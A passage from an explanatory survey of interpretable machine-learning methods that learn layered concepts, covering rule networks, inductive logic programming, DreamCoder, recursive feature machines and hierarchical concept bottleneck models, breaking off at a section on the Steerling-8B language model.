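Oⱼ is the probability that input j is sufficient on its own. The full model also has negative weights, which stand for negated inputs, and a term for relevant facts that the data don't include. The network recovered the winning lines exactly when trained on finished tic-tac-toe boards labelled by whether X had won. An earlier model of the same type, the Rule-based Representation Learner, ends in a weighted sum instead of an OR. It spread the rules over many units, so no single unit contained a whole rule.

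The products make deep versions hard to train. If an AND unit has 20 inputs and each factor is 0.5, a change in one input is multiplied by the 19 other factors, which makes it more than 500,000 times smaller by the time it reaches the output. Backpropagation passes the error down through the same products, so the error shrinks with each layer. Perreault and colleagues stop at two layers for this reason and because deeper rules are harder to read.

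Learned rules can be flat even when the underlying concept has layers. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) reports a test in which the true concept was "(x₁ or x₂) and x₄ and not x₃". The network returned two rules, "x₁ and x₄ and not x₃" and "x₂ and x₄ and not x₃". Together they are logically correct, but they don't define "x₁ or x₂" as a separate concept, so someone would have to recover it with the kind of compression shown above.

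Differentiable logic gate networks are deeper. Each unit takes two inputs, and training gradually selects which of the 16 possible logical functions it applies to them. The finished network is an ordinary digital circuit, so it can run very fast. But the standard design fixes the wiring at random before training, and training does not push gates toward computing anything a person would have a name for. The circuit as a whole can be as hard to follow as a neural network, even though each gate is simple.

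A rule learner given raw measurements needs intermediate concepts before it can learn sensible rules. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with time series and with images flattened into sequences. The system cuts each sequence into short overlapping pieces, groups pieces with similar shapes into patterns, and learns rules such as "if pattern 3 occurs in the first region and pattern 5 in the second, then the sequence belongs to this class". It trains the grouping and the rules together, so it also uses errors in the rules to improve the patterns.

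The patterns are intermediate concepts that nobody labelled, and a user can plot the pieces in a group to see what they have in common. However, a neural network does the grouping, and the rules built on the patterns define no further concepts, so the system learns only one level of them.

### Inventing predicates in logic programs

The rules so far test fixed columns of data. Inductive logic programming learns rules about relations between objects, using examples and a set of background definitions. In an example from Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, the task is to learn how to get from "machine" to "e", from "learning" to "g" and from "algorithm" to "m". The background definitions cover the first element of a list (its head), the rest of the list (its tail) and the empty list. The system can then learn two rules:

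- B is the last element of A if B is the head of A and the tail of A is empty.
- B is the last element of A if B is the last element of the tail of A.

The second rule uses the concept it defines, so two rules cover words of any length. A flat rule set would need a separate rule for every length.

Predicate invention goes a step further by adding relations that appear in neither the examples nor the background. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, report that early attempts failed because the search was too open-ended. For example, it was unclear how many arguments an invented predicate should have, or in which order. Later systems such as Metagol restrict the search with templates. One template, called "chain", is

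P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B).

It means that P leads from A to B if Q leads from A to some C and R leads from C to B. The system has to find relations to put in place of P, Q and R, and it can invent one if no known relation works. To learn a program that removes the first four elements of a list, Metagol can produce

inv1(A, B) ← tail(A, C), tail(C, B)

f(A, B) ← inv1(A, C), inv1(C, B).

The invented predicate, inv1, removes two elements, and f applies it twice. This takes four conditions, the same as a single rule that takes the tail four times. Invented predicates save conditions in longer chains. For example, removing 16 elements takes 16 conditions in a single rule but only eight with predicates that remove two, four and eight elements. In Metagol, the template also forces the split, because it has room for only two steps.

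The templates make the search manageable, but a person has to choose them, and the system can only invent concepts that the templates can express. Cropper and colleagues note that there has been little work on which templates suit which task.

An invented predicate is more useful if the system can reuse it. A 2014 version of Metagol learns from a set of tasks. It first solves the tasks that need only one rule and adds the solutions, including any invented predicates, to its background definitions. It then allows two rules for the remaining tasks, then three, and so on. This builds a hierarchy in which programs for harder tasks call programs for easier ones. The system solved tasks substantially better this way than by learning each one separately.

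However, saving every definition slows the search, because each one is another option to try at every step. A later system, Forgetgol, both adds and removes definitions, which reduced the search space and the number of examples needed. Another system, Playgol, generates random practice tasks and saves their solutions before starting on the user's tasks.

### DreamCoder's growing library

DreamCoder has a more selective way of deciding what to keep. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, start with a small programming language and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200. A task might consist of 15 lists of numbers, each with the output that the program should produce. The system repeats three phases:

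1. **Wake.** It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most probable ones first, and keeps up to five solutions for each task. A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions are likely to be useful.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for parts that they share, and turns the most useful parts into new library functions.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the neural network on two kinds of tasks, in equal shares: those it has already solved, and new ones made by running random programs from the library.

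In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises, roughly,

length of the library + total length of the solutions written with it.

This is the same trade-off as in the rule example, where h₁ and h₂ saved more length than their definitions added, and h₃ saved only as much as its definition added. The total also includes a measure of how well each program fits its examples, which matters for tasks with uncertain outputs.

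The rewriting matters because solutions can share an idea without sharing any obvious piece of code. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both go through the list in the same way, but in the basic language that common part is mixed up with the arithmetic. DreamCoder rewrites both programs to separate out the common part, which is the standard function "map". This pair has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings within the limit that Ellis and colleagues set. Their data structure represents all of these rewritings with about a million nodes and takes minutes to compute.

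In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to sort lists. It first discovered "filter", which selects elements that meet a condition, and used it to define a function that finds the maximum of a list. It used that function to define another that finds the nth largest element, which it then used to sort. The final program makes five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. In the original language, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

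The difference arises because search effort is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. If a language has ten functions, there are 10³² ways to choose 32 calls. Adding 20 library functions raises the choices at each step to 30, but a program that needs only five calls then has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible combinations. The extra choices still add work at each step, and the neural network reduces it by ruling out most of them for any given task.

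The library improved performance on tasks outside the training set. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it started with basic arithmetic and list functions and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It first built functions for vector operations. One of its functions expressed the general form of an inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force.

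Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In every domain, the full system solved more test tasks than versions without new library functions or without the neural network. Versions that saved whole solutions without compressing them also did worse. Deeper libraries were associated with more solved tasks, with a correlation of 0.79. The comparisons between versions are stronger evidence that reusable functions helped than this correlation is, since depth and accuracy both increase during training.

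DreamCoder avoids the main difficulty of deep rule networks because its lower-level functions are useful before the functions above them exist. "Filter" enters the library because it shortens solutions to easy tasks, long before the system can sort. The easy tasks play much the same role as the additional labels in Daniely's proof, so someone has to provide a suitable range of them. A system that received only the sorting examples would have no simpler programs to compress and would have to search for all 32 calls at once. The method also needs a lot of computing time. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, and learning the standard list functions from a minimal version of Lisp took about five days on 64.

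The sorting program is easy to explain. It gets the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But this explanation depends on knowing what the library functions do, and one of them is four levels deep. DreamCoder's functions, like Metagol's inv1, have no descriptive names, so a reader has to work out what they do from the code.

Language models can name the functions in a program library. LILO, which Grand, Wong and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to propose programs alongside an ordinary search. A separate algorithm compresses the solutions into library functions, and a language model then gives each function a name and a short description based on examples of its use. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in tests on text editing, drawing and reasoning about scenes. The names helped human readers, and they also helped the system, because the language model made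 better use of functions with clear descriptions. The names are still guesses, and a plausible one may not cover everything its function does. Unlike a label on a unit in a neural network, each name comes with the function's exact code, so a reader can check the name against the code.

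## Kernel methods that learn features layer by layer

Rule and program learners have to search through discrete definitions. A kernel machine avoids that search, because fitting one only requires solving a system of linear equations. It predicts from the similarity between a new input and each of the n training examples:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + ... + αₙK(x, xₙ).

The kernel K measures similarity, and training adjusts only the coefficients α. Because the designer chooses K before training, an ordinary kernel machine learns no features, and an irrelevant input variable counts as much towards similarity as a relevant one.

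### Learning which inputs matter

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the recursive feature machine (RFM), which adapts the similarity to the task. It measures the distance between two inputs x and z as

distance² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z),

where M is a square matrix with one row and one column for each input. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

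1. Fit the kernel predictor f with the current M.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which lists how fast the prediction changes with each input.
3. Replace M with the average gradient outer product (AGOP), M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The outer product of a gradient with itself is a table containing the product of every pair of the gradient's entries. If an input barely affects the predictions, its entries in M are close to zero, so it contributes little to distance in the next round.

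Suppose there are two inputs and the label always equals x₁. The training examples are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the similarity is exp(−distance²/2). The first fit gets all four labels right, but its predictions also depend on x₂. Increasing x₂ from the point (1, 1) increases the distance to every training example, so all the similarities shrink and the prediction falls towards zero.

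The gradient at (1, 1) is about (0.31, −0.24). The other three gradients have entries of the same size with different signs, so the off-diagonal entries of M cancel. The diagonal entries are the average squares, 0.098 and 0.057, and they become the weights for the second round:

| Round | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Prediction at (1, 3); the correct answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
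| 2 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.0029 | 0.99 |

By the third round, x₁ has almost 300 times the weight of x₂. Points that differ only in x₂ now count as nearly identical, so the model is also accurate far from its training examples.

### Reading the matrix

Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope of the predictions along one input, so a large entry marks an important input. The leading eigenvectors of M are the combinations of inputs along which the predictions change most.

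Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, read several models this way. For house prices in California, the largest diagonal entry belongs to longitude, which is plausible because the coast and the big cities are in the west. For breast cancer, the concavity of cell nuclei and the variation in their compactness have opposite signs in the top eigenvector, so they push the prediction in opposite directions. But a diagonal entry is an average of squares, so it doesn't show the direction or shape of a feature's effect. M shows that longitude matters, but not where prices rise and fall along it, as an additive model's curve would.

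Even so, M can reveal that a model relies on a bad shortcut. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an RFM to tell trucks from aeroplanes in photographs where the colour of a small star in the corner identified the class. Training accuracy was 100% from the start. Over several rounds, test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%, and the large diagonal entries of M became concentrated on the star's pixels, showing that the model had learned to recognise the star.

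The method came from an observation about neural networks. A layer with weight matrix W amplifies some directions in its input and shrinks others, by amounts given by the matrix WᵀW. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP for that layer's input. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found median correlations above 0.85 between the two matrices. They also compared RFMs with networks on 12 tasks using photographs of faces. On every task, the top eigenvector of M and that of WᵀW for the network's first layer had a correlation above 0.99. This is good evidence that RFMs and networks select similar features of the raw input. However, the match is closer when networks start with weights near zero, and the proofs cover only restricted settings.

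RFMs also do well on tabular data. On the same 121 datasets, they averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. The 2025 version, xRFM, splits large tables with a tree and fits a separate RFM in each leaf. Beaglehole and colleagues report that it had lower error than 31 other methods on 100 regression datasets and ranked third on 200 classification datasets. Those results predate the pretrained networks that led TabArena in November 2026.

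### Why an RFM is still flat

The distance defined by M is the ordinary distance between M^(1/2)x and M^(1/2)z, where M^(1/2) is the matrix square root of M. The learned features are therefore weighted sums of the raw inputs, and the kernel predictor combines them once. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only the features in a network's first layer.

Weighted sums cannot represent most intermediate concepts. Take four independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the function

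y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

The natural intermediate concepts in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ are "x₁ and x₂ agree" and "x₃ and x₄ agree". If the kernel predictor has learned this function perfectly, its gradient is (x₂, x₁, x₄, x₃). Every square of an entry averages 1 and every product of two different entries averages 0, so M is the identity matrix. The function x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the same M even though it pairs the inputs differently, so M shows that all four inputs matter but not which ones belong together.

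The coefficients α contain the information about pairs, with one coefficient for each training example. A single leaf in xRFM can have 60,000 coefficients. A reader can inspect M but can't follow how the predictor uses the features, so an RFM is harder to read than an additive model even though both are flat.

M averages over all the data, so it can also obscure which inputs matter in which cases. In an artificial example from Beaglehole and colleagues, the output depends on three inputs when x₀ is positive and on three others when it isn't. A single RFM marks all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM first splits the data on x₀ and then finds the three relevant inputs in each half. Its tree only chooses which RFM to apply, so no feature builds on another.

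### Deep RFM

Stacking RFM layers directly would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Deep RFM puts a nonlinear step between them. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, introduced it for images, and Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, studied a more general version. Each layer fits a kernel predictor to the current features z, computes M from its gradients, and then produces new features:

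z′ = σ(W M^(1/2) z + b).

The weights W are random and untrained. The fixed function σ either replaces negative values with zero or takes the cosine. For example, one unit might compute max(0, 0.7x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.3). A weighted sum of enough such units can approximate x₁x₂, so the next layer's M can select a direction that represents "x₁ and x₂ agree".

The image version computes M for small patches instead of whole images. Beaglehole and colleagues found that its first layer learned edge detectors, as convolutional networks do, without backpropagation. Learning features in further layers helped on two of five standard datasets:

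| Dataset | One layer of learned features | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93.0% | 93.0% |

These gains are modest, and 68% on CIFAR-10 is well below what ordinary networks achieve. The experiments were small because kernels for deep convolutional networks need a lot of memory and computing time.

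The random map also removes most of what made M readable. Each row of M corresponds to a named column or a pixel in the first layer, but to a random mixture of the first layer's features in the second. A large diagonal entry for unit 417 means that the predictions depend on that unit, but the unit has no name and would compute something else if W were redrawn. A researcher can still look for the inputs that activate a direction most strongly, but an ordinary network requires the same post hoc work.

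Deeper layers lose detail as well. Beaglehole and colleagues trained Deep RFMs on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. After 18 layers, all the training examples of a class had nearly the same representation. This effect also occurs in trained neural networks, where it is called neural collapse. In Deep RFM, multiplying by M^(1/2) causes the collapse, and the random map partly reverses it. The last layers represent little besides the class, so they are unlikely to contain features such as a wheel detector.

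### Recovering a hierarchy with label-weighted averages

Deep RFM has to fit the labels reasonably well before its gradients become informative. In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) look for features directly in averages of the data, without first fitting a predictor.

Their method learns targets with a specific structure. With 100 inputs drawn from a normal distribution, an example has these levels:

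- Ten hidden features, h₁ to h₁₀, are each a weighted sum of squares and products of the inputs.
- A single quantity s is a weighted sum of squares and products of the hidden features.
- The output is y = g(s), where g is a curve.

Written in terms of the raw inputs, s is a polynomial of degree four. The method recovers the levels from the bottom up:

1. For each training example, list all 5,050 squares and products of the inputs, centred and scaled, as a vector φ.
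2. Average y(φφᵀ − I) over the examples, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this average whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Each one gives the weights of a hidden feature.
4. Compute the ten hidden features for every example and average y(hhᵀ − I) in the same way. Apart from a constant factor, the entries of this ten-by-ten matrix are the weights in s.
5. Compute s and fit a curve from s to y.

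To see why the labels have to multiply squares, suppose y = h₁² − h₂², where h₁ and h₂ are independent standard normal variables. The average of y·h₁ is zero, so an ordinary correlation misses h₁. But y·h₁² averages 3 − 1 = 2 and y·h₂² averages 1 − 3 = −2, while the product of y and the square of an unrelated feature averages zero. With enough examples, h₁ and h₂ therefore stand out from the noise as eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 2 and −2.

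A kernel machine with a fixed similarity has to learn the whole polynomial at once. With d inputs and g(s) = s, it needs about d⁴ examples, or 100 million in this case. The layered method should need about d^2.5, or 100,000. That is roughly the number of unknown weights in the first level, which has ten features with 5,050 weights each. The second level needs only about 100 examples. If g is a polynomial of degree p, the fixed kernel needs about d^(4p) examples, while the estimate for the layered method stays the same.

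The proof does not fully establish these figures. It requires fewer than about d^(1/3) hidden features, or four in the example. It shows that the first average contains the right signal along the true hidden features, but Tabanelli and colleagues only conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover them. Their analysis of the second level also assumes that the first level is known exactly. In simulations with up to 120 inputs, the features emerged at about the predicted number of examples, including in cases outside the range of the proof. Like other forms of layerwise training, the method needs lower-level features to be correlated with the output, which rules out curves such as g(s) = |s|.

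Every feature this method finds is an explicit formula in the inputs or in earlier features, so in principle its features are easier to read than Deep RFM's. In practice, a formula with 5,050 terms is hard to read, and the method does not select for shorter ones. It may also return different features from those that generated the data. For example, h₁² − h₂² equals 2uw, where u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and w = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Even if u and w were the quantities people had names for, the method would still return h₁ and h₂. The predictions would be identical because the second level adjusts for the difference. Tabanelli and colleagues leave open whether feedback from later layers could identify the original features.

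Real data rarely have a known polynomial structure, so Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace the list of squares and products with random nonlinear units like those in Deep RFM. Each layer selects directions with a label-weighted average and then applies a new random map. They prove that this method can recover the hidden features from about as many examples as Tabanelli and colleagues predict, and argue, without a full proof, that Deep RFM would need about d⁴ examples.

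They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the labels reduced to animals and vehicles. It did better than random features without learning, and with little data it matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent. However, they don't offer it as a competitive way to train models. The first layer learned filters for colour, contrast and edges. One feature responded to edges of all kinds in the first layer, and its counterparts in later layers responded only to more specific patterns.

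Dandi and colleagues note that the weights of these directions are not directly interpretable and depend on the random draw. But they prove that as the layers get wider, the selected features approach fixed functions of the input, provided their eigenvalues are clearly separated from the rest. Two wide models trained on the same data with different random maps should therefore learn nearly the same features, even though their weights look completely different. A description of what a feature responds to could then carry over from one model to the other, but someone would still have to work it out.

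## Concept models with more than one level

The kernel methods in the previous section find features that nobody has named. A concept bottleneck model begins with the names. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and it has two parts:

c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c).

The network φ predicts concepts that people chose beforehand, and ψ, usually a weighted sum, predicts the label from those concepts alone. Training needs examples annotated with both the concepts and the label, and penalises errors in predicting either.

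Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, use the example of a car that predicts "pedestrian present" and "danger in front" from a camera image and then decides whether to brake. Suppose the braking score is

2 × pedestrian + 3 × danger − 2.5,

and the car brakes when the score is positive. If the network gives 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for danger, the score is −0.4 and the car drives on. A person who sees the danger can set that concept to 1, which raises the score to 2.3. Such a correction changes only the final answer. In most concept bottleneck models, correcting "pedestrian present" has no effect on "danger in front", because the network predicts each concept separately from the image.

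Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, divides interpretable networks into a backbone that processes the input, a step that turns its output into concepts, and a step that combines the concepts into a prediction. In most published designs, the last step is linear, so the readable part has only one level of concepts. A concept bottleneck model might have concepts for wheels, windows and cars, but it would compute all three from the same hidden features, and nothing in the readable part would define a car in terms of wheels. All the composition happens in the backbone, which is as opaque as any other network.

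### Three ways to add a level

Several models from 2026 organise their concepts into levels. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, look for levels inside concepts that a model has already learned. They start with a concept embedding model, which learns two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. The model mixes the two according to the concept's probability and passes the mixture to a linear layer. These vectors can hold unlabelled details. For example, a model trained only on the label "contains vegetables" may represent onions and carrots differently.

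To extract such details, Hill and colleagues collect the vectors for all the training images in which the model detects vegetables, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. Each direction it finds becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it receive a new label. They repeat this for the images without vegetables. Then they train a second model, called HiCEM, on the old and new labels together. It calculates the probability of the parent concept as

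p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that implies the parent and p⁻ is that of the likeliest sub-concept that rules it out. If onions have a probability of 0.9, carrots 0.3 and the likeliest vegetable-free sub-concept 0.2, then "contains vegetables" gets 0.85.

Some directions do not correspond to anything a person would recognise. On five of their six datasets, Hill and colleagues kept only sub-concepts that matched a list of known concepts withheld from training. They had no such list for ImageNet, so a vision-language model named the sub-concepts and 20 people checked the results. Participants agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. HiCEM was zero to two percentage points less accurate than the flat concept embedding model on all six datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits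 to computer-generated kitchens.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes HIL-CBM, a model with two levels of concepts and two levels of labels. The researchers asked GPT-4 to group specific classes into broader ones, such as border collies and Tibetan mastiffs into dogs, and to list features for recognising each class. A pretrained network turns the image into hidden features. One layer uses these to score general concepts, such as "has four legs", and another uses them to score specific ones, such as "black and white fur". The training targets for both layers come from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, so nobody has to label the concepts. Separate linear classifiers then predict the broad and the specific class.

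Two penalties link the levels during training. One encourages both concept layers to use the same regions of the image, and the other discourages contradictory answers such as "cat" and "golden retriever". The table gives accuracy on specific classes, in percent, for an earlier flat model (LF-CBM) and for HIL-CBM with and without these links:

| Dataset | Flat LF-CBM | HIL-CBM, levels not linked | HIL-CBM, levels linked |
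|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 74.3 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Places365 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |

The last two columns give the better measure of what the hierarchy adds, because the lower level without the links is a flat model. The gain is 3.5 percentage points on ImageNet but only 0.7 on CIFAR-100, where most of HIL-CBM's lead over LF-CBM has some other cause. Extra concepts don't explain the gain. When Xie and colleagues gave LF-CBM as many concepts as HIL-CBM has in total, its accuracy on birds and ImageNet rose by only about 0.1 points. The broad labels may help simply by giving the network more information during training.

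In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) arrange the classes in a tree. To build it, they average the CLIP embeddings of each class's images, repeatedly merge the most similar classes or groups, and prune the result. A language model proposes concepts for the classes, and each branching point keeps the few that best separate the classes. For a photograph of a cat, "fur texture" helps separate animals from vehicles at the top, and "pointed ears" helps rule out frogs, birds and deer further down.

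At each branching point, the model gives every branch a probability. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned correction factor. If the three steps to "cat" have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is about 0.68. On five image datasets, this model was as accurate as LaBo, a flat model with the same total number of concepts, or up to 1.3 percentage points better. It also needed far fewer concepts for each class, about 7 instead of 58 on CIFAR-10.

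### Are these levels compositional?

HIL-CBM predicts "dog" and "border collie" from the same hidden features through separate layers, and neither prediction is an input to the other. The model doesn't compute higher concepts from lower ones, so its hierarchy isn't compositional. Even after training with both penalties, the predicted specific class fell outside the predicted broad class for about 16% of ImageNet images.

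Concept Flow Models also have a taxonomic hierarchy. Every branching point takes the same CLIP embedding as input, and its result only determines how much weight the next branching point gets. The model resembles a decision tree with soft branches, and like a decision tree, it never builds a new feature from an earlier result.

HiCEM comes closer because it computes the probability of "contains vegetables" from the probabilities of onions and carrots. But it uses a fixed formula that acts roughly as an OR over kinds of vegetable. That formula could not represent InceptionV1's car detector, which combines wheels and windows in a particular arrangement. HiCEM also computes the sub-concepts from an earlier, uninterpretable vector for their parent.

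Even a taxonomy can make human corrections more useful. Correcting HiCEM's sub-concepts generally improved its accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced it. On bird and kitchen images, corrections helped HiCEM more than they helped a flat model with the same sub-concepts. One step in the correction procedure looks questionable for images with several sub-concepts. When a person marks onions as present, HiCEM sets the probability of every other vegetable to zero, even if the image also contains carrots.

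Xie and colleagues show examples of corrections to HIL-CBM but do not measure how often they work. In one, the concept "a bell" led the model to predict "church" for a bell tower, and changing two weights fixed the prediction. In another, correcting the broad class ruled out all the specific classes outside it. Wang and Paschke's main experiments don't include human corrections.

A fourth model, from *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026), gives clearer evidence that corrections can spread through a taxonomy. It uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of nodes in a tree does with depth. Each concept has a cone in this space and is active when the image's embedding falls inside it. The cones of specific concepts should lie within those of general ones, so when a user suppresses "animal",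 the model also suppresses "dog". In simulated corrections of wrong answers, this model reached the right answer for 19% more images than a flat one. However, it often activated a specific concept without its parent at the strictest activation threshold on a set of scenes. The parent was active for only 17% of active child concepts, compared with 8% in the flat model.

### Concepts defined by other concepts

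Debot and colleagues built a model, H-CMR, in which rules define some concepts in terms of others. A neural network first predicts a few source concepts and a vector of additional information about the image. The model then works out the remaining concepts one after another. Each has a small set of learned rules, and a second network decides how much weight each rule gets for the image at hand:

p(concept) = Σₖ (weight of rule k) × (result of rule k).

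Suppose "car" has two rules, "wheels and windows" with weight 0.8 and "headlights" with weight 0.2. If the model detects wheels and windows but no headlights, the probability of "car" is 0.8. If a person then corrects "windows" to false, both rules fail and the probability drops to zero. Any concept whose rules mention "car" changes as well. To prevent circular definitions, training gives each concept a priority, and a rule can only use concepts with a higher priority than the concept it defines.

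On four image datasets, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as models without rules that link concepts. When people corrected some of its concept predictions, its predictions of other concepts improved, which can't happen when a network predicts every concept separately. People can also write the rules themselves. In a task with handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and the model stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels.

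H-CMR meets the test for composition, with some limits. It learns how concepts are connected, but the concepts and their training labels have to come from people or another model, much like the labels in Daniely's proof. Its rules also don't necessarily build complex concepts from simple ones, and can instead describe dependences between concepts that aren't parts of each other. In the digit task, the model learned that each image contains only one digit, so detecting a 3 can rule out a 7.

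The network that weights the rules is also opaque. Debot and colleagues prove that with at least two rules per concept, H-CMR can represent any classifier that a neural network can, regardless of which concepts it has. When the concepts are poor, this is possible only because information about the image reaches the answer through the choice of rule. If two rules disagree, a user can read both and still not know why the model selected one over the other.

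Other models link concepts through a graph. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns the strength of the connection between each pair of concepts and passes information along these connections before classifying the image. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which concepts can influence one another, using a graph that a designer draws or an algorithm discovers. Debot and colleagues object that in existing models of this type, a user can see that "pedestrian present" affects "danger in front" but not how. Connection strengths have the same weakness because they do not show which combination of concepts produces the effect.

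Part-prototype networks, such as the bird classifier from Rudin's group, compose typical patches into classes in one readable step, but they don't build prototypes from simpler ones. Xie and colleagues describe hierarchical versions that learn prototypes for each level of a class hierarchy, so the result is again a taxonomy.

Prototypes can also define a concept. In an example from Barbiero, an image counts as "round" if its embedding is closer to those of an apple and a ball than to those of a fridge and a book. A user can look at the examples, but Brendel and Bethge's objection also applies, because the network may be comparing the images by something other than their shape.

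### Hidden information in concept values

A concept's value may contain information that its name doesn't describe, which is called information leakage. Suppose a network gives "striped" a value of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another. To a reader, both values mean "probably striped", but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a person corrects the value to 1, this extra information is lost, and the prediction may get worse.

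Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it only requires that a value predict its concept, not that the value contain nothing else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that also predicts each value from its concept, which should reduce the extra information. H-CMR rounds each concept to true or false before other concepts use it, which stops extra information from passing through the value, but information can still pass through the choice of rule.

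Leakage also grows with the number of concepts. Many recent models score each concept by its similarity to an image embedding z, so every score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. In two dimensions, two meaningless concepts could have the scores

c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂.

The final layer can recover the embedding exactly, since z₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/2 and z₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/2. Similarly, 512 independent concepts are enough to recover a 512-entry embedding, whatever the concepts mean. The bottleneck then doesn't restrict what a linear classifier can do with the original embedding.

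Wang and Paschke tested for this by replacing sensible concepts with random phrases of dictionary words. The flat model with sensible concepts is LaBo, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Flat, random phrases | Flat, sensible concepts | Tree, random phrases | Tree, sensible concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
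| Human actions (UCF-101) | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

Replacing the flat model's concepts with nonsense lowers its CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two percentage points, so that accuracy is hardly evidence that the model uses the concepts' meaning. The tree's accuracy drops by 15 points. But the tree still gets 64.9% on TinyImageNet with random phrases, so it reduces leakage without removing it.

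The improvement probably comes from the small number of concepts at each branching point. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random phrases as the whole flat model had, the tree's accuracy rose to about the flat model's level. Limiting the number of concepts in the flat model also reduced its accuracy with random phrases. A hierarchy is one way to enforce such a limit, and it also keeps vehicle concepts such as "side doors" out of the decision between cats and dogs. The remaining concepts can still be wrong. In one example, the tree activated "orange streaks" for a kingfisher that had none.

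HiCEM instead turns some of the hidden information into sub-concepts that people can inspect. In the task of adding handwritten digits, much of the information that the flat concept embedding model needed must have been in the whole vectors it passed on and not in the named concepts. That model reached 92% accuracy, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the same concept labels reached only 23%, even though it predicted those concepts almost perfectly. HiCEM also reached 92%, but it still passes whole vectors to the final layer, so some of what it uses may remain hidden.

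### Language models with concept layers

Guide Labs, an AI company, has applied the same idea to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. Before training it, the researchers used an automated system to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad ones such as "politics" to narrow ones such as "ranked-choice ballot counting".

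Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each token it predicts, the transformer produces a hidden vector h, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

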